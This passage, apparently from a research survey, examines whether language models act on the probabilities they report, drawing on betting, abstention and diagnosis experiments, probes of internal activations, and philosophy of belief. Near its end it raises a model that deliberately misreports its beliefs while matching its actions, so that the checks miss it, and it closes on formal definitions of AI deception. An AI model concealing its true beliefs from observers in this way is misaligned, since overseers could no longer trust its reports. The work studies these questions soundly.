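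She can ask these questions in separate conversations, so that the model makes its decision without seeing the estimate it gave. This is hard to arrange with people, who remember what they said and may act to match it. She can also ask the same question many times, in a new conversation each time, and count how often the model makes each choice. One search reveals only part of the robot's protocol, but with a language model she can sample as much of the protocol as her resources allow.

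It is difficult to infer a language model's beliefs from its actions because the observer doesn't know the model's goals. Economists who study people's beliefs usually pay them for good predictions and assume that they prefer more money to less. It is hard to make such an offer credible to a language model, or to justify assuming that it has any particular goal. The observer can tell the model what to aim for and hope that it complies, or look for a test that works whatever its goal is.

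### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told seven models what to aim for. In a warm-up, each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, in a market that put the probability of heads at 0.25 (or, in another version, 0.75). At 0.25, a ticket that pays $1 for heads costs 25 cents and is worth 50 cents on average, so a model that wants the highest average winnings should spend all its money on heads. If its utility is the logarithm of its money, it should be more careful, because losing everything would be infinitely bad. The best stake is then the fraction

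(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

of its money, where *p* is its own probability and *m* is the market's. Here that is a third. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models placed the best bet every time. Of the others, only Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, ever bet on the wrong side.

Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The questions all opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured a model's confidence in two ways, by asking it for a probability or by asking it to answer "T" or "F" and recording the probability it gave each letter. Then they gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet, stressing that it should bet in line with its beliefs.

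The right side of a bet is the one that the model's own confidence favours at the market's price. No model chose the right side more than 79 per cent of the time, whatever its goal and however the researchers measured its confidence. The GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets, on average, than not betting would have been.

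Each model probably made these errors by following a consistent rule, since its choices of side under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9. The rule may have been to bet on whichever outcome seemed more likely. A model that gives an outcome a 70 per cent chance should bet against it at a price of 80 cents, because the ticket costs more than it is worth, but a model following this rule would buy the ticket anyway. The warm-up could not have revealed this habit, because the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

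The market's probability is also evidence, and the models saw it only when they placed their bets. A forecaster who thinks an outcome is 70 per cent likely, and learns that the market puts it at 40, might lower her estimate to 50. She should then bet less, but on the same side, because her estimate is still above the market's. Learning from the price can therefore explain small bets, but it can't easily explain bets against a model's own forecast.

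Pal and colleagues also ran two tests that don't depend on a single best choice. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models may differ in how confident they need to be to answer without searching, so the researchers checked only whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 is perfect consistency, most scores were positive but well below +1, and some were about zero. In the other test, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and checked whether it stood by its more confident answers more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best at this, although they had done badly at betting.

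A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. Pal and colleagues found that calibration was a poor guide to whether a model acted on its confidence. The average correlation across their tests was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for how well the model did at the task. They thought it plausible either that their measures of confidence miss whatever the model relies on when it acts, or that the model has no fixed confidence to rely on.

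A model might also have a usable confidence and ignore the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models either answer a question or abstain. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. If a model's confidence in its answer is *c*, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)λ on average, so it should answer only when

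*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

This threshold is 50 per cent when λ is 1, about 91 per cent when λ is 10, and about 99 per cent when λ is 100. As the penalty λ rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported an average confidence of 85 per cent. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence only 18 per cent of the time.

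Wang and colleagues applied the threshold rule to DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidences to decide for the model when to answer. Its average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, improved from −0.80 to −0.12, so the stated confidences contained useful information that the model had not used. They were still too high, since abstaining on every question would have scored 0.

This behavior could mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 did not believe the confidence figures it reported, or that it believed every figure but cared much more about giving an answer than about the points. Telling a model what to want does not ensure that it wants it, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can still explain the same behavior.

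### A test for any goal

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, assumed nothing about which outcomes the model prefers. They looked for conditions that any near-rational agent's decisions must meet, whatever its goal, if it truly holds the probabilities it reports.

Their near-rational agent gives each action *a* a probability *q*(*a*), and sets these probabilities to maximise

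Σ *q*(*a*) · U(*a*) − C(*q*),

where U(*a*) is the action's expected utility under the agent's beliefs, and C is a cost that depends only on the probabilities. One choice of C gives the softmax rule. Another gives an agent that has a habitual way of choosing and pays a cost for departing from it. Utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the patient's description. Otherwise the observer could explain any decisions by saying that the model wants to do exactly what it does with each patient, and ascription would again be trivial.

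Yamin and colleagues call their first condition *sufficiency*. It holds when an observer who knows the reported probability can learn nothing more about the truth from the decision. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, and half of those turn out to have it. It rules out the disease in the other 60, and a fifth of those turn out to have it. The model has therefore sorted the patients using information that its reports left out.

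A near-rational agent that really gave all 100 patients a 30 per cent chance could not do this. A patient's description affects the agent's choice only through the agent's belief, which is the same for every patient, so any differences in its choices must come from noise unrelated to who is ill. The same argument applies to people who fear losses more than they value gains, or who exaggerate small probabilities, as long as these tendencies act on the belief and not directly on the description.

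The reported probability need not be accurate for a model to pass. If half of the patients in both groups had been ill, an estimate of 30 per cent would have been badly wrong, but the model would still have passed. This is reasonable, because an agent can act on a false belief. For example, all the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* were overconfident about whether they would succeed at a task, but a model can still act on an overconfident estimate.

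An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would also pass the sufficiency test, since its decisions would reveal nothing about anyone. A belief should guide action, so Yamin and colleagues added a condition of *monotonicity*. As the reported probability of disease rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. For each action, let *d*(*a*) be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. Then the average

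Σ *q*(*a*) · *d*(*a*)

must never fall as the reported probability rises. The observer doesn't know *d*, so she looks for any values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that meet the condition.

Here is an illustration with three actions, where "defer" means declining to make a diagnosis:

| Reported probability | All-clear | Defer | Diagnose | Average of *d* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |
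| Middle | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.51 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.85 |

The last column sets *d* at 0 for the all-clear, 0.82 for deferring and 1 for a diagnosis. The average then rises by about 0.34 at each step. These values of *d* make the smaller of the two steps as large as possible, and Yamin and colleagues use the size of that step as a score. The choices are strictly monotone if the score is above zero, and no utilities fit them if it is below zero. For example, with only two actions, no utilities would fit a model that diagnosed 20 per cent of the low group, 60 per cent of the middle group and 30 per cent of the high group.

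They proved that the two conditions are together all that behaviour can establish here. Some agent of this general type that truly holds the reported probabilities would produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes if and only if the data meet both conditions. Unlike Savage's representation theorem, this one does not require the agent to rank imaginary acts. The observer needs only the reports, the decisions and the facts about who was ill.

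If the goal is left open, a model that mostly diagnosed the disease in patients it had rated healthy could also meet both conditions. The observer would then have to say that the model preferred its diagnoses to be false.

### Four diagnoses and four models

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, came from real patient records. The other two, on children with fever and children who were crying, came from probability models that an expert in paediatrics had built. For each task they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The model gave its probability in one conversation and chose between diagnosing, giving an all-clear and deferring in another.

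Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of task and model. Even when the observer knew the reported probability, the decision still revealed something about the patient. Recalibrating the reports did not help, because rescaling them cannot restore information they lacked.

To measure how much information the reported probability left out, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the disease from that probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by about 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5 per cent for both GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, and 15 per cent for Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

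These are averages, and the results varied a lot between tasks. For DeepSeek-R1, adding the decision improved the predictions by 22 per cent on the heart disease task but made them slightly worse on the crying children task. A doctor who wanted to rely on a model's stated probabilities for a task would have to test the model on that task.

The results for monotonicity were better. The choices were strictly monotone in 9 combinations, and in another 6 the data were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. The only clear violation was small, with Llama scoring −0.011 on the fever task on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama also had the highest score, 0.27, on the crying task. Results were weakest on the diabetes task, where no model was strictly monotone.

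Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group of patients exercise, and gives a 10 per cent chance of diabetes to those who do and 30 per cent to those who don't. If it isn't told whether a patient in this group exercises, it should report 20 per cent. The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

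Other researchers have found similar faults. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their paper, that a model's revised probability could differ from the correct update of its earlier one by up to 30 per cent on average. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the profit a bettor could guarantee if a model offered bets at its own inconsistent forecasts. For one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, this profit was at least 0.1 per cent of the stakes on 48 of 100 sets of stock-market forecasts. These faults are inconsistencies among the probabilities a model reports, and an agent can have them and still act on each probability.

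### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

The probability a model states may be noisy, like its other answers. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder therefore treated the model's belief about a case as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that all its answers about the case reflect imperfectly. If the model acts as though it has a belief, an observer should be able to infer this number from some of the answers and then predict the others.

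The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether to recommend a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and considered whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

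Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve also asked for decisions, but stated the stakes in three equivalent ways. Take a bet that wins *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. It is worth accepting when

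*p* · *r* ≥ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/(*r* + 1).

At odds of 2:1, this gives a threshold of 33.3 per cent. The threshold is the same if missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient. A third prompt told the model to test if the probability was at least 33.3 per cent. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They assumed a simple relation between the hidden belief *z* and each decision. The log-odds of a "yes" are

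α + β · ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where α and β can differ between prompts but β must be positive. The higher β is, the more sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" at its threshold. If the threshold is 20 per cent and β is 3, the model would agree to test about 8 per cent of the time when *z* is 10 per cent, and about 83 per cent of the time when *z* is 30 per cent. If β is 0.5, these figures are 40 and 57 per cent, and the belief is much less useful for prediction.

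Without such restrictions, the hidden number could identify any set of sixteen answers, however incoherent, without summarising them. Here a higher *z* has to make every "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder also tried a second hidden number and more flexible curves, and neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They fitted these relations on some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They measured concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less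 capable models scored much lower.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting decisions of a kind the observer had never seen. They fitted their relations on two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted answers to the third, so that a bet, for example, was new. They also fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, and then predicted answers where both the domain and the way of stating the stakes were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked almost all the cases in the right order and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. When they inferred *z* only from the answers about likelihood, predictions for Werewolf from the other two domains were less accurate. Predictions for weaker models deteriorated much more in new settings.

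Attributing these beliefs to language models helps predict what the models will do, at least for the best ones, even in situations that weren't used to choose the beliefs. Dennett objected to attributing beliefs to a lectern because doing so doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

The observer may not need all sixteen answers. For the best models, the single stated probability gave her over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success she could get from all the other answers. For weak models, it gave a much smaller share.

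Some models acted on a consistent belief without following their instructions exactly. Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of *z* at which each model became more likely to say "yes" than "no", and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. An observer who knows this can still predict their bets, and might describe such a model as risk-averse or as having degrees of belief that it does not translate reliably into probabilities.

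### The model or the conversation

So far, "the model" has referred loosely to whatever has the belief. It could mean the trained program, which is the same in every conversation, or one running *instance*, which is the program together with the text of a particular conversation, including any reasoning the program has written out. Philosophers have also suggested something in between, such as the program while it plays a certain character.

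Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition assigns beliefs to local states, and the text of the conversation is part of an instance's local state. Two instances of one program may therefore have different beliefs, just as the robot's beliefs may differ before and after it sees the can. Experiments are needed to show whether they do. Different evidence should lead to different beliefs, but a model writes its reasoning partly at random, so two instances may also form different beliefs after reading the same case.

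Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had each model write five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then had the model continue each piece five times and give a probability, which produced 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

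They also asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. An instance's own answers about likelihood generally predicted its decisions better than the answers of another instance with the same case, and sometimes much better. But the other instance's answers were still somewhat predictive. The beliefs therefore seem to belong partly to the trained program, which gives its instances a similar starting point, and partly to the instance, which may reach a different conclusion through its own reasoning.

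This may account for some of the missing information that Yamin and colleagues found. They took the report from one conversation and the decision from another. If the model formed slightly different beliefs in the two conversations, the decision would give the observer information that the report did not, even if the model acted on its belief in each conversation. Rounding could have a similar effect, since a model that reports 30 per cent when its belief is 28 or 32 per cent may still treat the two patients differently. Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with the hidden belief they had inferred from all sixteen answers. For highly capable models, the remaining violation was below 5 per cent on their scale, which differs from the one Yamin and colleagues used.

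### How far the studies conflict

Some of the disagreement between these studies may reflect progress in the models they tested. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, three of them small or medium-sized open ones, while Smolin and Wilder included two versions of GPT-5.6 and found that coherence rises with capability. But progress can't explain all of the disagreement, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, and Smolin and Wilder also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely abstained in Wang and colleagues' study.

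Researchers disagree about when a model has failed to act on a reported belief. Suppose a model reports a 40 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease and declines a 2:1 bet that the patient has it. Pal and colleagues would count this as a failure, because accepting would gain 0.4 · 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. Yamin and colleagues would not, because an aversion to betting could explain the refusal. Smolin and Wilder would count it as a failure only if the model accepts the same bet for patients for whom its other answers suggest a lower belief.

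A model that answered every question, regardless of its confidence or the penalty, would do very badly by Wang and colleagues' standard. It would still meet Yamin and colleagues' two conditions, because an observer can learn nothing about the truth from a decision that never varies, and such a decision never moves in the wrong direction.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four non-reasoning models answer questions, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit each answer to a user or abstain. Reported confidence tracked whether the models committed to an answer more closely than whether the answer was correct. This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found, because a model may commit to the answers it is most confident in and yet fail to become more selective when mistakes have worse consequences.

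The strongest evidence of a conflict is therefore the bets on the wrong side. A dislike of risk could explain why a model bet too little, but not why it regularly paid more for a ticket than the ticket was worth by its own forecast. A taste for risk could explain that, as it may for people who buy lottery tickets, but the researchers had told the models to maximise either their average winnings or the logarithm of their money, and neither goal rewards risk for its own sake. Either those models were not acting on the forecasts they gave, or they were not pursuing the goal the researchers had set. Smolin and Wilder's bets were simpler, with fixed odds and no market forecast in view, so their results do not show that newer models would do better on Metaculus.

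### Yes-or-no questions and single decisions

All these tests of belief against action concern questions with two possible answers, either whether the patient has the disease or whether the model's answer is right. Yamin and colleagues' theorem also covers questions with more answers, such as which of three positions holds the can. When there are only two answers, the observer can order the cases from least to most probable and check whether the choices shift in that order. Beliefs about three answers don't fall along a single line, so she has to compare choices around whole cycles of beliefs.

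The model also makes only one decision per case and never sees what happens next. The can-seeking robot, by contrast, has to keep the same beliefs while it drives, and change them when it finds A empty. These experiments don't show whether a language model that spends hours on a task would keep a belief from one step to the next, or revise it in an orderly way when something unexpected happens. Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as an important subject for future work.

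Even a perfect result would not establish that the model holds the probabilities it reports. A model that always reported half its actual estimate would meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, because halving the estimates loses no information and keeps them in the same order. An explicit threshold would reveal a mismatch. If instructed to test patients with at least a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease, this model would start testing when its reports reached 10 per cent. But an observer could equally conclude that the model reports its beliefs accurately and is more willing to test than its instructions allow. These checks might also miss a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs and chose its actions to match.

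## Whether action is enough without the right internal states

Someone who thinks such a model really believes something other than what it reports must have in mind a difference that the tests miss, and perhaps one that would never appear in the model's behavior. Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition implies that two systems that act alike in every situation cannot differ in what they believe, provided they have the same goal and decision criterion and face the same possible worlds. The definition works from the protocol, so it allows the same beliefs for any two machines that share one.

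### A robot that looks up every move

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. A judge who saw only its replies would think it intelligent. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

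Suppose a can-seeking robot draws a map, works out where the can might be and plans a route. An engineer could, in principle, record what it does after every possible series of sensor readings and copy this list into a second robot, which only looks up its next move. The two robots would then have the same protocol. If the first one goes left because it treats A and B as plausible, an observer who ascribes beliefs from actions alone has to ascribe {A, B} to the second one too. But many people would say the second robot has no beliefs about the can.

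One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. With ten possible readings at each of twenty steps, the list needs more than 10²⁰ entries, which would fill about 100 million terabytes at one byte each. Any real machine that behaves this well for long must work out its moves using less storage, so good behaviour is strong evidence that something inside the machine keeps track of the can. But anyone who gives this reply accepts Block's main point, because they are treating behaviour as evidence of belief and not as what belief consists in.

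McGregor and colleagues avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. They regard a description of a system's mechanism and a description of its goals and beliefs as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. Finding the list inside the robot would therefore not refute the ascription of {A, B}, which means only that the robot acts *as if* it had that belief. They leave open, as they do for thermostats, whether a true agent needs anything more.

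Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise that very simple creatures could meet this condition. The look-up robot seems to meet it too, since an observer can predict its route far more easily from its goal and the belief {A, B} than from the 10²⁰ entries in its table.

Some interpretationists want to exclude such cases. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. For a pure interpretationist, a system has a belief if others can suitably interpret it as having that belief, so the look-up robot believes that the can is at A or B. A supplemented interpretationist adds background conditions, perhaps that the system does not simply store all its responses in advance. That condition would rule out the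 look-up robot, as most people want, but it makes a robot's beliefs depend partly on its internal workings.

### Beliefs that never show

Hilary Putnam had already described the opposite case, in which the inner state is present but the behaviour is missing. In "Brains and Behavior" (1963), he imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and then people who neither admit to being in pain nor have any inclination to admit it. If such people are possible, pain is not a disposition to behave in a certain way.

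To adapt this to belief, suppose a robot's planner concludes that the can is at A or B and stores that sentence, but another part of its program makes it take the middle route whatever the planner concludes. A maximin observer would ascribe the belief {A, B, C} to the robot, but an engineer who read its memory would say that it believes "A or B".

Ordinary concealment is less of a problem for a definition of belief based on action. A poker player with a strong hand keeps a blank face because she believes the hand is strong and wants the others to keep betting. Someone who infers from her face that she has a weak hand has misjudged what she wants. Her other actions, such as refusing to fold, will also show what she believes.

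The robot on the middle route has no such other times, because its planner's conclusion would make no difference in any situation. Under Stalnaker's definition, then, the robot does not believe that the can is at A or B. That seems reasonable for a stored sentence that nothing in the robot ever uses. It is harder to accept for a person who silently reasons about the can, expects to see it at A or B, and is surprised to find it at C.

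On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain it, believing something involves dispositions to act in certain ways, to enter other mental states, and to have certain conscious experiences. A being with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case of a believer. Both the silent reasoner, who has only the inner dispositions, and the look-up robot, which has the outward ones but lacks most of the inner ones, are borderline. The account therefore explains why people disagree about these cases, but it means that whether something has a belief doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer.

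Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires conscious experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted humanity, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

They also point to machines on which the rival accounts mostly agree. A *language agent* is a language model inside a larger program that keeps a written record of its observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and added their suggestions to its plans. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs and desires to this agent because its many conversations would otherwise have little in common. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored sentences can read them in its files.

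### Seven biscuits and the square root of 49

Two systems might also share a belief about the world but represent it differently. Someone who counts the biscuits in a tin believes that there are seven. That belief is true in exactly the same possible worlds as the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, so a belief assignment cannot include one without the other. If she wants one biscuit for each guest, both beliefs lead her to invite the same number of people. Yet a child who can count but cannot multiply seems to have only the first belief.

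This is another consequence of logical omniscience. One response is to treat speech as a kind of action. The child says "yes" when someone asks whether there are seven biscuits, and "I don't know" when someone asks about the square. Stalnaker thought that this kind of ignorance is about words. The child believes the one fact that both sentences express, but does not know that the second sentence expresses it.

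The same difference can show without any questions. Suppose a robot takes out seven plates for seven biscuits and also has to open a cupboard whose code is the square of the number of biscuits. If it tries codes at random, its behaviour shows that it has not worked out the square. The difficulty is in describing this behaviour. The code is 49 in every plausible world, so no belief assignment makes guessing at random a best choice. To describe the robot, an observer has to drop the assumption that it sees all the consequences of its beliefs, as Konolige and others did with their models of stored sentences.

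For many machines, the distinction is not worth making. The can-seeking robot never has to square anything, and an observer can predict its route just as well by treating equivalent descriptions of the can's position as one belief. People who look for beliefs inside language models often want to ignore differences in wording too. If a model seems to believe that the cup is to the right of the dog but not that the dog is to the left of the cup, they suspect they have measured something about the sentences rather than a belief about the cup.

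### Four standards for a belief inside a language model

A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it changes in a series of stages called layers. To find out what the activations represent, researchers often train a separate, usually small program, called a *probe*, to predict some fact from the activations alone. For example, a probe might predict whether the sentence the model has just read is true.

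Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked when researchers may treat what a probe finds as a belief. They accepted that many theories of belief require no internal representation of truth. They recommended looking inside language models anyway, because researchers had little behaviour to work with and could not pay the models for good forecasts, but could fully inspect their activations. Their point about behaviour has weakened since, because people now use language models as agents that take long series of actions.

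They proposed four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it too.
- *Coherence*: it gives logically consistent answers, covers combinations such as "P and Q", and does not change when someone rewords a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same representation works across subjects, and researchers can read it the same way in each.
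- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

A probe's accuracy is not enough because other properties can coincide with truth in the sentences researchers use. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Later researchers dealt with many of the problems that negation causes, but Friedman and Duede write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that there is still no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

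Coherence has the same weakness. A representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as consistent as a representation of what is true, so a probe trained to find consistent answers might find either one.

The standard of use adds action to an account that began with the model's internal states, much as Hadley identified a belief base by what the program acts on. Suppose a probe perfectly classifies sentences as true or false from a model's activations, but none of the model's later computations depend on the pattern the probe found. The pattern carries information about truth, but by this standard it is not much like a belief. Researchers can test for use by changing the pattern and checking whether the model's output changes as they would expect if its belief had changed.

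The look-up robot would have trouble meeting the uniformity standard. Its place in the list determines its next move, so the robot certainly uses that place. But the entries for histories that point to A need not have anything in common that an engineer could recognise, and a rule for reading beliefs from them might be as long as the list itself. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards give a reason, independent of the robot's behaviour, to deny that it has beliefs.

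In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) investigate internal representations and dispositions to act separately. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear.

Friedman and Duede think that even a representation that met all four standards might not be a belief. People sometimes *accept* a statement, meaning they treat it as good enough to act on whether or not they believe it. Someone planning an outdoor wedding may accept that it will rain and hire a tent, while thinking it will probably stay dry. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, have to fit together fairly well, and can concern any subject. But they vary with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. If the tent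 cost ten times as much, the planner might stop accepting that it will rain, but her estimate of the chance of rain would not change.

A probe that labels sentences as true or false in a single setting cannot show whether the stakes or the evidence affects the model's representation. Researchers could use a probe to find out, but they would have to change the stakes and the evidence separately. That would require studying the model across many situations, which Friedman and Duede recommend.

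### A model that walks into walls

If a language model makes a bad move, it may be wrong about its situation, want the wrong thing, or fail to act on what it believes and wants. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid of walls and open squares to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 attempts, with 3,194 moves in all.

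They trained probes to predict from the model's activations where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they took the probes' probabilities as an estimate of its beliefs. To estimate what it wanted, they looked for values of the possible situations that made its actual moves most probable under a softmax rule. They then measured the *belief–action gap* for each move *a*,

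R = max E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)],

where *g*(*a*) is the estimated value of the situation that *a* leads to, E is the average over the beliefs the probes found, and the maximum covers all four moves *a*′. The gap is zero if no other move has a higher expected value. It therefore measures how far the model departs from the agency hypothesis, with averaging as its decision criterion.

Suppose the probes give a 0.8 chance that the model is at one square and a 0.2 chance that it is at another. Moving up is worth 1 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 0 from the first and 2 from the second. The expected values are 0.8 for up and 0.4 for right, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.4. If the model knew where it was, it could expect 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 1.2, which is 0.4 more than the best it can expect without knowing. Okcu and colleagues count this increase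 separately from the gap, as the value of perfect information.

They measured the gap twice, once when the model had to choose immediately and once after it had reasoned. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the beliefs that the probes found became less precise. In situations outside the probes' training data, the probes picked the model's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's moves thus fitted its estimated beliefs and values better after reasoning, but apparently not because it had a clearer idea of where it was.

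Wrong beliefs do not explain all the bad moves either. In the 2,465 steps where every probe was correct both times, the gap was still 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 afterwards. Okcu and colleagues also examined three moves into a wall, and when they asked the model in a separate query whether the way was blocked, it correctly answered that it was.

These moves are a difficult case for ascribing beliefs from actions. An observer who assumed that the model wanted to reach the goal and always chose the best move would have to conclude that it believed the way was open. The model's answers suggest that the information was available to it and that it failed to act on it. But the answers come from a separate run of the model and may draw on information that it did not use when it moved. There are also only three cases, and an observer who allowed for occasional mistakes would not need to ascribe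 a false belief.

The estimates of the model's preferences are fairly weak. They predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards in situations not used to fit them, where guessing would get 25 per cent. Some apparent failures to act on beliefs may therefore be errors in the estimated preferences. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the fall in the gap may reflect a change in the values. They acknowledge that their measurements do not identify the cause of each bad move.

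Their other results suggest that the model's preferred move often changes without a belief being corrected. In a smaller set of attempts, they interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model preferred, and asked it about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any of the model's six answers about the current situation switching between right and wrong. On average, the model settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning.

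The reasoning text had a strong effect on that choice. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from a different situation, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the new text and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. They also tried to change its choice by editing activations that they could use to predict how decided it was. Pushing these activations in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, as often as a random push of the same size.

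The failed edits show that researchers may be able to read information from a model's activations without being able to control the model by editing them. They did not test whether the model used its beliefs about its position, because the edited activations concerned its choice of move. To show that the beliefs found by the probes met the standard of use, Okcu and colleagues would have had to change the position represented in the activations and check whether the model moved as though it were in the new position.

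### Deception as a practical test

When a system may be trying to deceive someone, it matters whether its beliefs differ from what it says. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief in terms of action so that the idea of deception could apply to any system. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that the statement is false.

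*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) combines this kind of definition with a behavioural definition of intention. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it. In one example, S commands an army that may be strong or weak, and T decides whether to attack. S always stands its ground, so T holds back. If the army is weak, T falsely believes that it is strong. S intends T to hold back, because if T were going to do so anyway, S would retreat whenever its army was weak.

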